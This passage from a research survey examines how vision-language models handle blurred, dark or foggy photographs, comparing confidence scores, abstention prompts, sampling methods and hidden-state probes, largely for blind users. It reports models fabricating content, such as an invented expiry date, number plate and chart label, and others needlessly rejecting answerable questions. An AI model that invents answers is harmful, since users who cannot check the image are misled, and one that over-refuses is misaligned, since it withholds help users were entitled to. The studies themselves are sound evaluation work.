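After quantization, the small model lost less than two points of accuracy but much of its ability to flag errors. Among the 4-bit versions, the larger model scored much better than the small one on internal confidence but only slightly better on stated confidence. The larger model stated its confidence as a number every time, but the AUROC of those numbers was 0.60 or less in 8 of the 19 conditions.

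A developer normally sets one confidence threshold and can't adjust it for each photograph. Ferdous therefore set a threshold on internal confidence at which each model answered 90% of the clean photographs, and kept it for the damaged ones. Under strong glare, the small 4-bit model answered 65% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions. The larger model answered 44% under strong glare and 39% in severe low light, without any errors. But with about 100 photographs per condition, it gave only about 40 answers in each, so its true error rate could still be around 7%.

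In severe low light, the 16-bit version of Qwen2-VL-2B scored 22% in the first study and 60% in the second, although both appear to have used the same food dataset and damage settings. The scoring rules may account for some of the difference, since in the second study Ferdous gave credit to replies that named the right dish but ignored the requested format. In both studies, accuracy fell far below its level on clean photographs, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

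A larger model's internal confidence isn't always informative either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model from the same family, had an internal confidence of about 0.999 throughout a test on everyday photographs. A developer would need to check the score on their own model and questions before relying on it.

### How far confidence lags behind accuracy in fog

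Labels such as "severity 3" have no physical meaning, so it is hard to tell how bad a picture must be before a model fails. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used fog instead and measured its density in metres of visibility. They took 1,000 outdoor photographs, estimated the distance to each part of the scene and computed how fog would change its brightness:

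I = J × t + B × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βz)

J is the original brightness, B the brightness of the fog, z the distance, β the density of the fog, and t the share of the original light that gets through. Visibility V, the distance at which only 2% of an object's contrast remains, is 3.912/β. When visibility is 62.5 metres, about 53% of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through. When visibility is 7.8 metres, less than 1% does.

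Five open models with two to five billion parameters had to identify the object in a red box by choosing from four options. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B. The last two columns come from separate runs in which the researchers added a fifth option, worded in one of two ways.

| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
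|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

To summarise the lag in one number, Fauzan and Surya define the blind-spot width:

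W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on clean pictures to chance, and V_aware is the same halfway point for confidence. W is 0 if both fall together and positive if confidence falls later, in thicker fog. A W of 1 means that visibility must shrink tenfold beyond V_acc before confidence has fallen halfway.

For Qwen3-VL-2B, V_acc is 12.4 metres. Its internal confidence never fell to the halfway point of about 0.63, even at 1.95 metres, so W is at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80. Four of the five models had an internal W of at least 0.79, so their confidence lagged behind their accuracy by at least a factor of six in visibility. The fifth, SmolVLM2, had a W of only 0.07, but it was underconfident even on clear pictures.

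Internal confidence worked well in light fog and failed in thick fog, much as it did in Ferdous's dark photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B's AUROC fell from 0.98 at 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. A test with a plain grey image suggests why. The model's internal confidence was 0.82, about the same as in the thickest fog, but its accuracy was 26%. Internal confidence measures how strongly the model favours one answer, and this can be high even when the model answers from expectation and doesn't use the picture.

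Even with the added instruction to give a low number if the image was too unclear, Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence in the thickest fog was still 0.96. In the largest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.61 while internal confidence fell only to 0.84, the reverse of the pattern Ferdous found in Qwen2-VL. With five models and different measures, this doesn't show that stated confidence improves with size, but it does show that internal confidence isn't always the more responsive score.

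The distances in metres are less certain than W, because software estimated the depth of each scene. If every estimate were double the true depth, all the visibilities would change by the same factor and W would stay the same. The metres are still useful for comparison with ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image distortions. Fauzan and Surya found that its five levels of fog are equivalent to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At those levels all five models were within five percentage points of their accuracy on clean pictures, so a benchmark that stopped there would not reveal the failure.

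### "Too unclear" and "I don't know"

The extra answer option tracked accuracy much better than either confidence score. The more successful version read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". Qwen3-VL-2B's use of that version reached its halfway point at a visibility of about 14 metres, slightly before accuracy did. When the option read "I don't know", the halfway point came at about 8 metres, after most of the accuracy had gone. In the underwater version of the test, the model never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the questions.

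The wording mattered less for other models. At 7.8 metres in fog, InternVL3.5-2B chose "too unclear" for 97% of the questions and "I don't know" for 85%. The figures for Gemma-4-E2B were 92% and 91%. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clean pictures, so the option was useless for that model. Naming the reason helped one model a lot, but developers would have to test the wording on their own models.

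Fauzan and Surya don't establish why the longer wording works better. "I don't know" could refer to a lack of knowledge about the object, while "the image is too unclear" describes the picture itself. A model may choose the longer wording because it matches a foggy scene, without estimating whether its own answer would be right. The results at medium visibility fit that explanation. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 74% of the questions correctly when it didn't have the "too unclear" option, but chose that option for 64% when it did. It therefore chose "too unclear" for at least 38% of the questions even though it had answered them correctly without that option.

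The "too unclear" option also failed almost completely on yes-or-no questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a car?" At 7.8 metres, the four models other than SmolVLM2 chose it for at most 10% of these questions. In thick fog, these models answered "no" to nearly everything, usually with very high internal confidence. "No" apparently meant that the object wasn't visible. A blind user who asks whether a packet contains nuts could get the same "no" whether the packet has no nuts or the label is unreadable.

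### Averages and individual photographs

Average confidence can fall while the confidence for a particular picture rises. In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, Muhamath (2026) took five steps to remove the part of the picture that a question depended on. Internal confidence rose instead of falling at 43.6% of the steps, not far from the 50% expected from random movement. It rose at least once in 92% of the sequences. An assistant that used confidence to choose between two photographs of the same label could therefore easily choose the worse one.

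Image damage can also lower a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 kinds of damage and found cases in which a model gave the same answer but assigned it a lower probability. They also found that accuracy sometimes rose because unstable wrong answers happened to become right. Neither change is visible from accuracy figures alone.

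### Current commercial models

Measurements from late 2026 show large differences between commercial models. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large real photographs, and included an option saying that the image doesn't show enough detail. They then looked for questions that a model got wrong with only the whole photograph but right when it also received enlarged sections. In most of these cases, the detail was in the original file but too small in the version the model processed. The table shows how the models answered these questions with only the whole photograph.

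| Model | Chose "not enough detail" | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

All four models disclosed the problem about half the time. When they guessed instead, Claude's stated confidence was usually low and Gemini's was always high. The Claude results are good evidence that stated confidence can work as a warning, unlike the near-constant numbers from Qwen2-VL. Some answers also changed from right to wrong when the researchers added the enlarged sections, so chance contributed to the figures. OpenAI's models are missing from the comparison because the service rejected most of the relevant photographs as too large.

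The same Gemini models rarely claimed to read printed codes that were far too small. Vohra and Xu suggest that the task explains the contrast, since a code has to be read exactly but a multiple-choice question always allows a plausible guess. The codes also showed that stated confidence can be ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reported high confidence for 98% of the unreadable codes, but in every such case they had also reported that the code was unreadable, and their confidence was in that judgement. Scoring the confidence number alone would have counted these correct admissions as overconfident answers.

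In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in scientific charts so that they could not be read or inferred from their surroundings. GPT-5.2 invented content for 96% of them. In one chart it read the blurred label "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", a category that didn't appear anywhere in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71% of cases, although the two models had described the original charts about equally well, with scores of 90.2 and 91.6 out of 100. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. Gemini did well here but badly in Vohra and Xu's study, so a developer can't infer a model's behaviour from its brand. However, the two studies tested different versions and used different answer formats, with Oamen and colleagues allowing free answers.

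*VB* found a similar split with real photographs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate but differed sharply in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and Moon asked models to predict, before answering, how far image damage would lower their accuracy. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted a fall under blur, and 23 overestimated it, often predicting that accuracy would fall to zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra made much closer predictions, with errors within 3 points of the error of a forecast based on other models' results. Models can therefore predict that blur is harmful in general, but this doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

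Kim and Moon also found evidence favoring internal confidence in newer models. They measured how well each confidence score tracked a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task, after removing the difficulty that all models share. For the open models, the correlation was 0.26 for internal confidence averaged over five answers per kind of task, and 0.13 for the confidence that models stated directly after answering. Both correlations are modest, and they apply to whole kinds of task rather than single photographs.

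### From test images to users' photographs

The two studies by Ferdous, the fog study, and the study by Borszukovszki and colleagues all used software to degrade good pictures. None tested bad framing, the most common flaw in the VizWiz photographs. Ferdous tilted pictures by no more than 20 degrees, while a user's photograph may be sideways or upside down. Severe darkness, where confidence failed most clearly, is much rarer in VizWiz than bad framing.

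All of these researchers except Borszukovszki and colleagues also used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A list of four dishes gives the model a plausible guess and rules out a partial answer such as "some kind of soup". A user who asks "What is this?" supplies no list and no "too unclear" option, so the abstention rates in fog probably overstate how often the same models would report a problem unprompted. All the models in these four studies had seven billion parameters or fewer, apart from the three older commercial ones. Even Vohra and Xu tested only the small and middle tiers of each company's range.

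Ferdous, and separately Fauzan and Surya, recommend a separate check of image quality before the model answers, because no confidence threshold can catch errors once the confidence score no longer changes with image quality. Neither paper tested such a check. It would also need to depend on the question, since some questions can be answered from even a very poor photograph.

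## How long answers combine an admission of failure with a best guess

The tests in fog made a model choose between naming the object and reporting that the image was too unclear. In a written reply, an assistant can do both. For example, it can admit that it can't read the lettering on a tin, add that the picture looks like peaches and suggest a better photograph. Huh and colleagues built a dataset of such replies, VizWiz-LF, with 4,200 long answers to 600 questions from VizWiz. They also labelled the function of each sentence, so we can estimate how often an admission and a guess occur together.

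### The questions and who answered them

The team started with 2,500 random pairs of photographs and questions from VizWiz. They removed incomplete questions and questions about the VizWiz service itself, then picked 150 pairs from each of four types. Identification questions ask what an object is, description questions ask about features such as colour, and reading questions ask for text. The fourth type covers everything else, including requests that combine several questions.

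Blurred and dark photographs remained in the sample. Crowd workers had marked 230 of the 600 questions (38%) as unanswerable, a larger share than in VizWiz as a whole, perhaps because the sample was split equally between question types.

Each question received seven long answers, one from a person and six from models. Twenty people with experience of describing images for BLV users wrote the human answers. They spent an average of 3.9 minutes on each, compared with 36 seconds for the original crowd workers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision (GPT-4V), Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and four open models: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. All six date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the expert answers and the method of analysis are still useful.

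The experts' answers averaged 41 words, GPT-4V's 73, the other models' between 12 and 27, and the crowd's 1.7.

### Eight roles for sentences

Huh and colleagues sorted sentences into eight roles. The examples in this table are invented replies to someone who sent a blurred photograph of a can and asked what was in it.

| Role | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Confirms what the user photographed | "Your photo shows a can with a yellow label." |
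| Answer | Addresses the question with an answer | "It might be canned peaches." |
| Answer Failure | States an inability to answer the question | "I can't read the name of the fruit." |
| Auxiliary Information | Adds something the user didn't ask for | "The can is on a wooden counter." |
| Auxiliary Information Failure | States an inability to add such information | "I can't see how much the can weighs." |
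| Explanation | Gives the reasoning behind a statement | "The lettering is out of focus." |
| Suggestion | Proposes a new photograph or another way forward | "Try holding the can farther away." |
| Miscellaneous | Adds nothing new | "I hope this helps!" |

A sentence can have up to three roles. The labels record a sentence's function regardless of whether it is true, so a wrong answer still counts as an Answer. They also don't record hedging, so "These are canned peaches" and "These might be canned peaches" get the same label, although only the second expresses uncertainty.

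Five of the researchers labelled 180 replies by hand, with three people checking each one. GPT-4 then labelled the rest, using definitions and eight worked examples. The team checked its labels with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of sentences in a given role that GPT-4 found with the share of its labels for that role that were right. For Answer Failure, GPT-4 scored 0.79 against the human labels, almost the same as the human annotators' 0.80 against one another. It scored 0.84 for Answer but only 0.60 for Explanation, so the figures for explanations are less certain.

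### How often an answer and an admission occur together

The table shows what share of replies to the 230 unanswerable questions contained each role. The third column is calculated from the first two.

| Source | Answer | Answer Failure | Both, at least | Explanation | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% | 56% | 18% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-4V | 64% | 59% | 23% | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini | 87% | 14% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
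| LLaVA | 87% | 14% | 1% | 24% | 15% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 62% | 42% | 4% | 37% | 13% |
| BLIP-2 | 76% | 16% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| InstructBLIP | 90% | 10% | 0% | 17% | 5% |

The calculation uses the fact that two shares that add up to more than 100% must overlap:

share with both ≥ share with Answer + share with Answer Failure − 100%

At least 18% of the experts' replies contained both roles (62% + 56% − 100%). The share is exactly 18% if every reply contained at least one of the two roles, and higher if some contained neither, up to a maximum of 56%. For GPT-4V, the share is between 23% and 59%.

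The reply about pasta sauce includes a guess, "The color suggests it might be a jar of pasta sauce", and a warning that the text is "not completely legible". The user learns what the jar probably holds and why the answer is uncertain.

Gemini usually answered in one sentence and rarely included a warning. When a user asked for the expiry date of a non-dairy cheese, the expert said the date was not visible, and GPT-4V said the photograph was too blurry and asked for a clearer one. Gemini gave the date as 06 05 2023. The VizWiz dataset became public in 2018, so Gemini almost certainly invented the date.

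Not every reply with both roles contains a best guess. In one worked example for GPT-4, the reply describes part of a bottle with a blue label and then states that the contents are impossible to identify. The description counts as an Answer, but it is a partial one and not a guess at the contents.

Other users asked two questions at once, including one who wanted a car's make and model and its number plate. The expert described a white Chrysler, could not see the model and said the plate was blurry. GPT-4V suggested a Chevrolet Corvette and withheld the plate number on privacy grounds. Gemini named a Chevrolet Cavalier and gave a complete plate number, with no warning about either. The 18% and 23% may therefore include replies that answered only part of a question or only one of two questions.

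GPT-4V's figures also conflict with the same paper's abstention experiment, in which Huh and colleagues report that it admitted failure on 82% of the unanswerable questions, not 59%. Both figures should measure the share of replies with at least one Answer Failure sentence. If 82% is right and the 64% for Answer also holds, at least 46% of GPT-4V's replies contained both an Answer Failure sentence and an Answer sentence.

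The role frequencies imply that GPT-4V admitted failure on 46% of all 600 questions, and the abstention experiment gives 47%, but the two results differ on which questions those were. For the experts, the results agree on unanswerable questions but not on answerable ones, where the share of replies that admit failure is 6% in one result and 16% in the other. Huh and colleagues released the role labels for every sentence, so other researchers can count the overlap directly.

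### Telling the models to abstain

Huh and colleagues then tested whether an instruction would make the models admit failure more often. They told the models not to invent answers and to abstain if a question was unanswerable. The instruction defined a question as unanswerable if the photograph was too blurred, bright, dark, obstructed or badly framed to recognise its content, or if the relevant object or text was not visible.

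A reply counted as an abstention if it contained at least one Answer Failure sentence. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. Each cell shows the result without the instruction, then with it.

| Source | Recall | Precision | Abstention rate | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
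| GPT-4V | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 47% → 56% | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Gemini | 0.14 → 0.51 | 0.78 → 0.65 | 7% → 30% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 → 0.74 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 7% → 41% | 0.43 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.42 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 23% → 50% | 0.52 → 0.64 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.16 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.59 | 11% → 47% | 0.27 → 0.54 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 → 0.72 | 0.63 → 0.53 | 6% → 52% | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Experts (no instruction) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.60 |

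With the instruction, Gemini abstained on about 117 of the 230 unanswerable questions, up from about 32. It also abstained on about 63 of the 370 answerable questions, up from about 10. Whether this is an overall improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than an unnecessary abstention.

GPT-4V abstained on about a quarter of the answerable questions before it received the instruction. With the instruction, it abstained on about 14 more unanswerable questions and about 40 more answerable ones, and its answer accuracy didn't change. Its warnings then appeared on more than a third of answerable questions, which gives users less reason to take any particular warning seriously.

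The other models' rise in answer accuracy may partly reflect their extra abstentions rather than better readings of legible photographs. Huh and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each reply with the crowd's short answer. For an unanswerable question, that answer is "unanswerable" or "unsuitable", which an abstention can match.

With the instruction, GPT-4V, Gemini, LLaVA and InstructBLIP also gave more explanations and additional information. Qwen-VL-Chat and BLIP-2 more often gave only an answer or an admission of failure, so their users were less likely to learn what was wrong with the photograph.

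The team tried two other methods, which brought no overall gain. In one, the model looked for mistakes in its own reply and revised it, which lowered GPT-4V's recall from 0.82 to 0.70. In the other, the model answered five times and GPT-4 picked the most consistent reply. This raised LLaVA's recall to 0.29 but hardly changed Gemini's.

The repeated answers also show how much a single reply can depend on chance. In one example, a user asked whether the left or the right side would turn off an oven. Gemini, which had received the abstention instruction, replied once that the image was too blurry to tell, chose the left side twice, and chose the right side twice. An abstention rate averages over this variation, but a user normally sees only one reply.

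### When one sentence counts as an abstention

A single Answer Failure sentence makes the whole reply an abstention, so very different replies get the same label. Another worked example uses a photograph of shelves full of video games. The reply opens with an admission that the exact number is hard to make out, then gives estimates of 11, 30 and 27 games for the three shelves and a total of at least 68. The opening admission makes it an abstention, just like "I can't answer that."

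Under this rule, recall measures how often a reply contains an admission, whether or not it also contains a guess. A model could raise its recall by adding "I can't be certain from this photo" to every wrong guess, and the user would still get the false answer along with the warning.

The rule also groups missing evidence with other reasons for not answering. Huh and colleagues list "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request" as an example of an abstention, in reply to a question about an expiry date. That sentence doesn't mention the image. GPT-4V's refusal, for privacy reasons, to give a number plate would also fit the definition of Answer Failure, even if the plate were legible.

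*TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics questions about videos, uses a different rule. Its AI judge counts a hedged reply as an answer if the model still commits to one. The pasta sauce reply, an abstention under the VizWiz-LF rule, would probably count as an answer under this one. Two papers can therefore report very different abstention rates for identical replies.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted partly right answers separately from abstentions, labelling 35 replies "partially correct" and 43 "partially incorrect". Sorting replies only into "answered" and "abstained" would lose this distinction. But their scheme has no separate category for replies that admit failure and also offer a guess, and it applies only to answerable questions.

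*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for assistance to blind and low-vision people, lists giving a definitive answer to a blurry or ambiguous image and leaving out important visible information as failures. An assistant can avoid both in a combined reply by describing what it can see and marking its guess as a guess.

### Experts and crowd workers disagree about answerability

Recall and precision also depend on which questions count as unanswerable. VizWiz-LF uses the crowd's labels as ground truth, but the experts often disagreed with them. In this table, an expert "answered" if the reply contained no Answer Failure sentence.

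| Crowd label | Expert answered | Expert admitted failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 309 | 61 | 370 |
| Unanswerable | 99 | 131 | 230 |

In Huh and colleagues' counts, experts and crowd agreed on 440 of 600 questions (73%), of which 309 were answerable and 131 unanswerable. The paper states the agreement as 52%, which matches the 309 answerable questions alone and so appears to leave out agreement on the unanswerable ones. Its abstention results also list the experts' accuracy against the crowd's labels as 0.73.

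Even 73% is only moderate agreement. If experts and crowd had assigned their labels at random, at the same overall rates, they would have agreed on about 54% of the questions. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of the disagreements arose because experts gave partial answers. When a user asked for all the spices in a cabinet, several crowd workers wrote "unanswerable". The expert listed the jars with readable labels, including celery salt, oregano and black pepper, and noted that others had no visible label. In another case, the crowd labelled a photograph of a hand holding a bottle "unanswerable", though some workers had suggested lotion. The expert described a pink bottle from the brand Avon with some French text, which could help a user looking for a particular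 lotion.

Disagreement in the other direction often occurred when an expert didn't recognise a specific object. In one case, the expert was unsure what a purple crocheted object was but described its ball and loop. Crowd workers had called it a dog toy or a cat toy. The expert lacked knowledge of the object, and a sharper photograph might not have helped.

The crowd's label can also hide disagreement among the workers. For a blurred photo of shoes, some workers gave the brand as Vans and others as Keds, so the question counted as answerable. The expert replied that the photo did not show the brand label. The scoring rule counted this abstention as wrong, although some of the workers' answers must have been wrong too.

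The reverse happened with a ready meal that Huh and colleagues use as an example. Six of ten workers gave an answer, such as "chicken pot" or "potatoes", while three wrote "unsuitable" and one "unanswerable". "Unsuitable" was the most common single reply, and the question is labelled "unanswerable". Under the original VizWiz rule of at least five votes in ten, it would be answerable. GPT-4V called the meal "Chicken Hot Pot", which fits the workers' answers, but the scoring treats this as a failure to abstain.

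The comparison records only whether the experts answered, not whether they were right. Each question had just one expert, so the comparison can't measure how often experts would disagree with one another. The experts also had far more time than the crowd, and at least one searched Google for a missing detail.

Still, the disagreement affects how the models' scores should be read. Without any instruction, GPT-4V matched the crowd's labels on 77% of the questions, more often than the experts did, and LLaVA matched them on 78% with the instruction. Neither result shows that the model has better judgement than a trained describer. If the crowd was too quick to reject a photograph, a model that also rejected it got credit for withholding information the user could have had.

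Newer work uses the same kind of labels. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) treats VizWiz's official labels as the ground truth for when a model should abstain. He and Chen set a stricter threshold for their VizWiz training examples. They required at least seven of ten workers to call a question unanswerable, and most of their examples had nine or ten such votes. This removes many disputed cases, but also many photographs that call for a partial answer.

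### Newer models

He and Chen's September 2026 test better reflects current behaviour, though its photographs don't come from BLV users. It contains 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions. The table gives results for the three commercial models it covers, first when the researchers asked only the question and then when they asked whether the image was enough to answer it.

| Model | Abstained when given only the question | Unanswerable questions it identified when asked | Answerable questions it accepted when asked |
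|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

The low rates in the first column, which covers only unanswerable questions, don't show that models have become less candid since GPT-4V. Many VizWiz photographs are obviously poor, while He and Chen's questions mostly concern small or hidden details in ordinary photographs. Their AI judge also classified each reply by whether it refused to answer for lack of evidence, and its instructions included no rule for replies that combine a guess with an admission.

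The last column shows that a model can be cautious without rejecting as many answerable questions as GPT-4V did. GPT-5.4 mini identified nearly nine in ten unanswerable questions and accepted about the same share of answerable ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified almost every unanswerable question but also rejected most of the answerable ones.

Unprompted abstention also depended on the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 48% of the unanswerable questions about text and symbols, but on 8% of those about counting. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern. This is mildly encouraging for a blind user with an illegible label, although the test contains only about 20 unanswerable questions of that kind.

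High recall alone can also be misleading in newer tests. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a version of LLaVA recognised 96.7% of unanswerable questions once the prompt allowed it to reject them, but it also rejected almost all the answerable ones. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on questions about the positions of objects, some unanswerable because something blocked the view. Some models abstained often but imprecisely, while others abstained rarely but more accurately. None exceeded 55% on both precision and recall.

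## Methods that make a model say what it cannot see

Telling a model to abstain makes it report more often that it cannot read a photograph, but it also makes it reject photographs it could have read. Developers can instead compare several of the model's answers to the same question, examine the numbers it computes internally, or retrain it. These methods produce a score or a decision, which the assistant still has to put into words.

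### Repeating the question with noisy copies

Semantic entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, uses the chance variation between a model's replies. Software sends the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes how evenly they are spread over the groups. If all the answers mean "peaches", the entropy is zero.

In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy can miss errors about images. They took misleading images that Qwen2.5-VL had got wrong and estimated how certain the model's internal representation of each one was. The model's repeated answers varied when the representation was uncertain, but when it was certain, the model mostly repeated its mistake, such as calling a bag a pouch every time, so semantic entropy was low.

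Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, varies the image as well. Software makes ten copies of the photograph, each with faint random noise, and the model answers the unchanged question once for each copy. A language model groups the answers by meaning, and the software picks the most typical answer in each group as its prototype. The uncertainty score is the average distance in meaning between the prototypes, weighted by group size:

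u = Σ wₖ × wⱼ × d(pₖ, pⱼ), summed over all k ≠ j

Here wₖ is the share of answers in group k, pₖ is the group's prototype, and d is the distance in meaning between two prototypes.

Suppose the model answers "peaches" for six copies of the blurred can, "pears" for three and "tomato soup" for one, and that the distance is 0.5 between the two fruits and 0.9 between either fruit and the soup. Each pair counts twice, so u = 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.342. With nine answers of "peaches" and one of "pears", u would be 0.09. If all ten answers meant peaches, u would be 0, even if some were worded "canned peaches" and others "a can of peaches".

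Some earlier methods also reword the question, but Huy and colleagues leave it unchanged because rewording can have more effect than the picture. Rewording moved the numerical representation of an image and its question almost five times as far as noise did. They then combined reworded questions with noisy images and grouped Qwen2.5-VL's answers. On average, 54% of the answers in a group came from the same wording and 39% from the same noisy image. A high score could therefore mean only that the model is sensitive to phrasing.

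On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that need general knowledge, the method's error-detection AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.80 for five open models. It beat twelve other methods on every model, sometimes narrowly. For Qwen2.5-VL it scored 0.783, compared with 0.774 for the next-best method and 0.702 for semantic entropy. Adding noise to the images raised semantic entropy's score to 0.761, so the noise accounts for most of the improvement over semantic entropy. On VILP, whose images contradict what the question suggests, the method scored only 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL.

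The method needs eleven answers to each question, including the one the user sees, which makes it slow and expensive. None of the five test sets consists of poor photographs. Cropping could be a particular problem, because adding noise can't restore a word outside the frame. A model that calls a cropped box of Sprite Zero "Pepsi Zero" may give the same wrong answer for all ten noisy copies.

A comparison by He and Chen also suggests that repeated answers are a weak guide to answerability. On their test questions, semantic entropy classified 69.0% correctly with a small Qwen model, and a method that varies both the image and the question classified 58.7% correctly. A classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers computed at each layer, reached 82.3%, but unlike the sampling methods, it was trained on similar questions.

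### What hidden states reveal about answerability

*TRAPSBench*, from August 2026, tests whether a model's hidden states contain information about answerability that its replies omit. It consists of 1,404 matched pairs from a physics simulator, each with one answerable and one unanswerable case. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in the second video. In 500, the second video stops before an unpredictable event, such as a die tumbling, ends. In the other 702, the video stays the same and the question changes, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

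The benchmark's score rewards correct answers and selective abstention together:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − needless abstention)

Accuracy and needless abstention are shares of the answerable cases. A model scores 0 if it always abstains or never abstains. The table shows six of the sixteen models. The last column gives the score when the prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

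| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | Needless abstention | Score | Score with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced reasoning | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% | 2.8% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
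| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.224 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score without the instruction, 0.292, but still answered about half of the unanswerable cases. The instruction raised abstention with little change in accuracy for most models, so the researchers infer that the models could already detect many of the gaps. Gemma is a partial exception because its needless abstention rose to 25.6%.

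More direct evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether a case is answerable. The researchers trained each probe on one part of the benchmark and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning what a particular scene looks like. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of twelve such transfers was from videos with a hidden outcome to questions with a false premise, with an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers limited the unanswerable cases to those for which the model had invented an answer, the AUROC was still 0.87.

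The 0.91 is optimistic. The researchers used the test cases' correct labels to choose the best layer for each transfer. Half of the twelve transfers scored below 0.83, and the weakest scored 0.57.

They also changed the hidden states to see whether the information affects replies. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable cases from the average for unanswerable ones and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction v, which they added to the hidden state h while the model wrote its reply:

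h′ = h + αv

When the prompt allowed "I don't know", adding the direction v with α = 10 raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention on answerable cases from 11% to 54%. Subtracting v lowered its abstention on unanswerable cases from 67% to 32%. The direction therefore influences abstention and is not just correlated with it. With an ordinary prompt, however, adding v raised abstention on answerable cases only from 0% to 1%. Steering affected LLaVA-Video-7B's abstention with either prompt.

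Based on these results, the researchers attribute the fault to expression, not perception. The model's hidden states contain the information that something is missing, but this often doesn't change the reply. Written reasoning can show a similar gap. In a sample of cases where the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL invented an answer, its reasoning had expressed doubt 24% of the time.

He and Chen found much the same result with unedited photographs. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even when the researchers asked only the question. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to simulated videos.

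Neither study shows that perception is adequate for every poor photograph. A wall across a scene is easy to detect, but small print can disappear when software shrinks the picture, and a probe can't recover a distinction that the hidden states don't contain. The steering experiment isn't a remedy either, because it made the model abstain on questions it could answer. Adding the same direction for every question would probably increase both useful and needless abstentions.

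### Training a model to decide before it answers

Rep2Act, a method by He and Chen, trains a model using the information in hidden states. The model's output starts with one of two tokens, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, followed by a short explanation and a reply that match the token. Software chooses the token by averaging two probabilities of A, one from a classifier on the hidden states and one from the model's own next-word probabilities. If the average is at least 0.5, the model answers.

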